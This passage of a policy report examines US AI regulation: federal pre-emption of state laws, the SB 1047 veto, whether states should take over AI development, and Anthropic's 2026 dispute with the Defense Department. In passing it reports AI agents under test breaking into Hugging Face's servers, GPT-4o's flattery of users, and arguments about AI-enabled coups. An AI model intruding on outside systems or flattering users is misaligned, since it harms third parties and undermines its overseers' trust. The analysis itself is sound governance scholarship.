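Federal law can pre-empt state law, which prevents states from enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties objected,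 and the final defence bill did not include the measure.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, as Cooley notes.

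One can reasonably argue for a single national law, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty different sets of deadlines and definitions would cost money without making the model safer. But the states' laws on frontier AI are so far quite similar, partly because New York copied California's definitions. A federal law that removed the state laws without adding comparable duties would leave developers with less oversight than they have now.

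Developers and investors have spent heavily on elections to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours light national rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

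These sums are far larger than any fine under the state laws, which suggests that the donors care mostly about what future laws might require. A legislator considering an audit bill now knows that supporting it could bring a well-funded opponent, although campaign spending does not prove that any politician changed a vote.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for a board committee and an outside auditor, similar to the audit requirements that Newsom vetoed and Hochul removed. But it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. It counts as level 1 on this report's scale until a company changes its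 procedures because of it.

The elections of 3 November 2026 had not changed any of these laws by the end of the month because the winners had not yet taken office. In California, term limits barred Newsom from running again, so a new governor will decide on any stronger bill from January 2027. Federal bills that Congress has not passed by then, including any that would pre-empt state laws, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

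### Capture, delay or judgment

Critics of the veto often call it regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The circumstances lend this view some support. Most of the largest developers and their investors opposed SB 1047, and Newsom opened his veto message by praising California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state also depends on the industry for tax revenue, which the Los Angeles Times credits with helping to turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-led the expert group Newsom appointed, had publicly opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

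Other evidence counts against capture in the strict sense. The industry was divided, with Anthropic and Musk leaning towards the bill. Newsom's experts recommended new duties for developers, and he signed many of them into law while the White House and some of the same investors were trying to stop the states from regulating AI at all. No published document or testimony shows that he vetoed the bill as a favour to a company. A governor can also share an industry's view simply because he fears losing jobs.

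The veto weakened regulation more than it delayed it. SB 1047's fines would have applied to violations from January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, though some of its duties would have started earlier. Two years after the veto, no American state had banned unreasonably dangerous releases, no required audit had taken place, and the maximum fine was a small fraction of what SB 1047 allowed.

Newsom's judgment about the release ban was defensible, given the ban's unclear wording and its effect on published models. But the reasons in his veto message do not justify losing the audits or the broad duty to report incidents. In New York, Hochul removed almost the same provisions from a different bill, which suggests that the result was not peculiar to Newsom. It points to steady pressure on governors from an industry that can threaten to leave and pay for campaigns.

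SB 1047 might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Its ban on risky uses exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI could already have stopped its test at any time. But the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to have a written rule about when to do so. OpenAI adopted such a rule only after the attack. Newsom vetoed the bill, and two years later, in autumn 2026, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

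## What would be lost if states took over the work

California has tried to control AI developers through laws and lawsuits. Some writers think governments should go further and run the development of advanced AI themselves. A state could escape the boards, courts and investors that companies face, but this objection is weaker than it looks because several of those channels seldom changed what a company trained or released. The clearest effects, though, often came after outsiders saw what a company had done, and they would see much less of a secret state programme.

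### The argument and its weakest step

The objection is that moving the work from companies to states would remove restraint, because companies answer to several accountability channels at once, while a state, especially one at war, can suspend its own checks or hide from them.

Counting every accountability channel, however weak, can make the loss look larger than it is. Losing investors as a channel, for example, would probably reduce safety only slightly.

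How much restraint would be lost depends on how much a state doing the same work would be restrained compared with companies. Suppose outside pressure delays 4 of every 100 risky releases by companies. If a state's own overseers would delay only 1, the transfer would mean 3 fewer delays per 100 releases. If they would delay 6, it would mean 2 more, even though boards and investors would no longer have a role.

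Democracies have kept some of their checks on power during wars. Their voters can also remove a government, a check that companies lack. For example, nobody outside Meta can remove Mark Zuckerberg.

### Proposals for and against a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive or nonprofit board should command a technology that might be as powerful as nuclear weapons. He trusted a military chain of command, supervised by Congress and the courts, more than the governance arrangements that failed at OpenAI in 2023.

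In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission proposed giving AI and cloud companies long-term government contracts and priority access to supplies.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tentatively disagree. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argue that replacing several competing projects with a single centralised one would reduce racing between Western developers but might lead China to speed up. Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power, because there would be no comparable project to limit it. They also doubt that security requires centralisation, since a government could help several companies protect their models.

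*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that rival states might sabotage such a project before it succeeds. Sabotage would bring the work closer to wartime conditions, when a state's checks are weakest.

Aschenbrenner and Forethought are partly addressing different questions. Aschenbrenner compares a good government with a careless start-up, while Forethought compares one powerful project with several that can check each other. A government could supervise several companies without merging them, and a single company could become dominant without government help.

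### Ownership, contracts and direction

The loss depends on how a state takes over. It could own the laboratory, buy the work from companies, or leave the companies in private hands and tell them what to do.

State ownership would remove the most accountability channels. A federal laboratory would have no shareholders, and state laws such as California's SB 53 would generally not bind it. People it harmed could sue the United States for negligence, but not under strict liability or over decisions that involved policy judgments. A government could pay far more in damages than OpenAI could, which eases the judgment-proof problem, where a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. But taxpayers would pay those damages, so the officials who took the risk would bear little of the cost.

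A company working under a government contract keeps its board, investors and published rules, and can decline the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract expire the following year. Other companies continued the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's.

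Secrecy weakens the accountability channels that still apply to a company working as a government contractor. Directors without a security clearance cannot see classified work. If only one member of OpenAI's safety committee had a clearance, the others would have to rely on that person's judgment about a model they could not discuss. Contractors can also often share the government's immunity from lawsuits when they build what it specified.

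State direction of a company is harder for outsiders to recognise than state ownership. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and it protects them from liability for damages that result from complying. The board of a company under such orders still meets and its shares may still trade, but officials make some of the most important decisions. After an accident, the company could blame the officials whose orders it had followed, and they could blame the company because it had run the tests.

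Courts have sometimes limited this power. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The steel companies could bring that case because they were still private, whereas a government laboratory cannot sue the president over an order.

### What would replace each channel

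The table pairs each channel with its nearest counterpart in a democratic state. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside their own departments.

| Channel | Record with companies | State counterpart | Under secrecy | In war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and safety committees | OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays; the 2023 board failed to remove Altman for good | Inspectors general | They can read secret files, but the defence secretary can block some inquiries | Leaders have more reason to block or ignore them |
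| Staff | They ended OpenAI's silencing terms but are not known to have stopped a model | Civil-service dissent | Officials can go to an inspector general or Congress, but may go to prison for telling the press | Dissent can look disloyal, and soldiers cannot resign at will |
| Reputation and published promises | Users got a faulty update withdrawn; OpenAI's own rules delayed parts of Astra | Elections | Voters cannot judge a programme they have never heard of | Some countries postpone elections or censor the press |
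| Investors | They pushed OpenAI towards an ordinary corporate form | The legislature's control of spending | Few members know what a secret budget pays for | Legislators rarely refuse money for a war |
| Lawsuits | They cost money and probably led to protections for teenagers | Court review of government action | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Judges defer more to the military |
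| Laws and inquiries | They produced duties to publish, with no known fines under SB 53 | Legislative committees | A few members hear evidence they cannot repeat | Leaders can ask them to wait |

These counterparts have sometimes worked in secret and during a war. In a May 2004 report, the CIA's inspector general criticised the agency's secret interrogation programme, and the agency's director suspended the harshest methods within weeks. The agency resumed them within months, and the public could not read most of the report until 2009. In 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a military research programme meant to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. The funding cut would look like level 4 on the scale used for companies, except that parts of the research continued at other agencies, as the National Journal reported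 in 2006.

The same checks failed completely during the Manhattan Project. In 1943 a Senate committee investigating military spending began asking about a huge factory in Washington state. The secretary of war asked the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, to stop, and Truman agreed. He received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. That July, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on published terms. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

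Inspectors general are also easier to remove than they appear to be. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

On the evidence so far, boards and investors would be a fairly small loss. The larger loss would be the people outside a company who can find a fault and publish it. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, reporters obtained OpenAI's exit agreements, and a victim announced the Hugging Face attack. In each case, the company acted soon after the problem became public. State overseers with security clearances could do some of a board's work, but they cannot easily replace millions of users or reporters who obtain documents.

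### The Hugging Face breach in a classified programme

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and announced a break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. What would have happened if the models had belonged to a classified government programme? The answer here is based on reasoning rather than evidence, and assumes the same test, faults and victim.

Even if the laboratory had worked in secret, Hugging Face would have noticed the intruder, because the damage was on its own servers. It would still have told the police and could have published its announcement on 16 July. The public would have known about the break-in but not who was behind it.

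Staff on a secret state programme might have found the cause about as quickly as OpenAI did. But OpenAI learned of the attack partly by asking Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details. The programme's staff would have found that request harder to make, since it would have revealed that they held the details. They could have asked another agency to pass it on without explaining its source.

The largest difference would have come after the attack. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Officials in a classified programme would have told their superiors and perhaps an inspector general, and a few members of Congress might have heard in a private session weeks later. Hugging Face might have received a confidential explanation, or none. The police might have traced the attack to a government computer and then been ordered to stop investigating.

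Outsiders would probably have tried to identify the attacker anyway, and they could have wrongly blamed China or Russia. During a crisis, that mistake could be more dangerous than the break-in, because the government would have to either reveal its programme or let the false accusation stand.

Past accidents in secret weapons programmes suggest that the truth could take anywhere from a week to more than a decade to come out. In March 1968, nerve agent from a test at an army site in Utah drifted over nearby farmland, and about 6,000 sheep died. The army denied responsibility, but within about a week a senator's office released a document showing that the test had taken place. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military cause only in 1992.

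Both programmes were secret, and both accidents had victims off site. Only the American victims had a senator and a free press. A democracy's classified AI programme would probably be more like the Utah case, though dead sheep are easier to link to a nearby test site than a computer break-in is to a distant machine.

Even a quick leak would have been less useful than OpenAI's disclosure. METR and Redwood Research could not have published their analysis of the agents' behaviour without the government's permission, and state attorneys general could not have obtained classified federal records with a subpoena. Other developers would also have had fewer details to check their own tests against.

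If the agents had broken into another secret government system instead, there would have been no independent victim, and only the programme's own staff could have raised an alarm. At OpenAI, the staff on call in June had decided not to stop the test.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Department of Defense

A private company can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did in 2026 in a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

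American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always barred the defence department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The department accepted these restrictions, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

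That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had it. It relied on the department to keep its word, or on someone to reveal a breach. The US military had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and Just Security also cites its use in operations in Iran. Anthropic did not object to military use in general.

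On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term, or he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with military systems. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential.

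Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, this all happened on the eve of the US-Iran war.

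#### The department's case

The department argued that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product can be used for. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He later said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception.

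In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on. This is a strong argument about accountability, because Congress and voters can punish the department for a bad decision about surveillance, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. If every supplier enforced its own view of a just war, elected officials would have less control over the armed forces.

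The argument is weaker where the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do, because "all lawful uses" then includes uses that legislators have never considered. The department's technical case was also weak, since its own lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

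#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the constitution forbids, and had given it no chance to respond first. She added that the department could choose another supplier but had gone much further.

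The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more cautious, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

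On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law at issue in California concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington covered "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The designation covers the department and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

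The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and lost its place only when it refused a contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The refusal and the publicity came too close together to tell from their timing which mattered more, and Hegseth complained about both in his announcement.

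On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

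#### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The company estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers asked it what the ban meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the federal drug regulator. But Anthropic could afford to refuse a $200 million contract, and its record listing that November suggests investors did not see the ban as fatal.

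The refusal did much less to restrain the department. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement gave him an alternative within hours. One company's refusal cannot stop the government while a competitor is willing to sell. The department is not publicly known to have changed its policy on surveillance or autonomous weapons because of the dispute.

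The appeals ruling also makes refusal riskier for other companies. As the National Law Review points out, the majority's reasoning could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

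Still, a government laboratory could hardly have refused in this way. Its director could have objected in a memo or resigned, but the government could then have appointed someone more willing. The disagreement would probably have stayed secret. Because Anthropic was independent, the public learned about the department's demand and two courts examined the department's reasons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

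No published account credits Anthropic's refusal to its board, its trust, its investors or any other channel in the table, and the decision appears to have been Amodei's. The dispute is therefore better evidence for keeping the maker of a technology separate from its most powerful user than for corporate accountability. That separation can survive when the state works with developers through contracts, although refusing the state is expensive. It would be weaker under close state direction and would disappear under state ownership.

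### Could the companies' channels become stronger?

One reply to the claim that little would be lost is that today's accountability channels are new. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI stopped its models much sooner in September 2026 than it had in June. Moving the work to a government now would give up these improvements before anyone knew how well they worked. The Illinois audits, for example, would probably not cover a federal laboratory.

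The transfer might also be hard to reverse. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a secret programme would be reluctant to hand it back to companies, and its researchers would know secrets they could not take to a new employer. If the work stays in companies, a state could still take it over later.

The channels can weaken as well as strengthen. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, OpenAI loosened its framework, and New York removed the audit requirement from its law before any audits began. Anyone who predicts stronger channels has to explain why the next few years will differ from the last few.

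Checks on a state can also improve. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed decades of abuses by American intelligence agencies, which had opened citizens' mail and spied on political groups. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and a special court to approve some surveillance. These reforms lasted, but they came after about twenty years of secret mail opening. If advanced AI can do irreversible harm, overseers may need to discover problems much sooner.

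Just Security proposes an oversight body that is independent of companies and governments, has binding powers and is funded by the whole industry. Such a body would be useful whether companies or states did the work. A company could give it access by signing an agreement, but a classified programme would have to grant the body's members security clearances, which the government could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

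### Could a state stop more easily?

Supporters of a government project can reply that a state has less reason to hurry. It doesn't need to please shareholders or release a new model before its revenue falls. It can also order every developer in the country to stop on the same day. Companies that agreed among themselves to stop would risk an antitrust suit.

A state could also impose much stricter security. A military laboratory could put its computers on a physically separate network, with guards and searches at the door. These measures might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which would have been better than disclosing it quickly. Aschenbrenner also hopes that a project with a secure lead over China could use some of that lead to work on safety.

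There is some historical evidence that a state can stop work it has begun. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, and the military destroyed its stocks. No company in the cases described so far has given up anything comparable. The Soviet Union also had the power to stop, but it secretly expanded its own programme despite signing a treaty in 1972 that banned such weapons.

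States also have their own reasons to hurry. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, yet the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist widely reported to have left the project on moral grounds when the German threat faded. Similarly, the Department of Defense pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions in 2026 as a war approached.

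The power of staff could shrink further as AI improves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden of Forethought argue that leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that those people can refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could manage with far fewer of them. The same change would weaken staff at companies, though companies, unlike states, do not command armies.

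Governments' ability to order AI developers to stop is a reason for them to regulate AI, and they can have that power without building models. A government that both built and regulated models would have to judge its own work. The United States tried this with nuclear power, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the commission put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.
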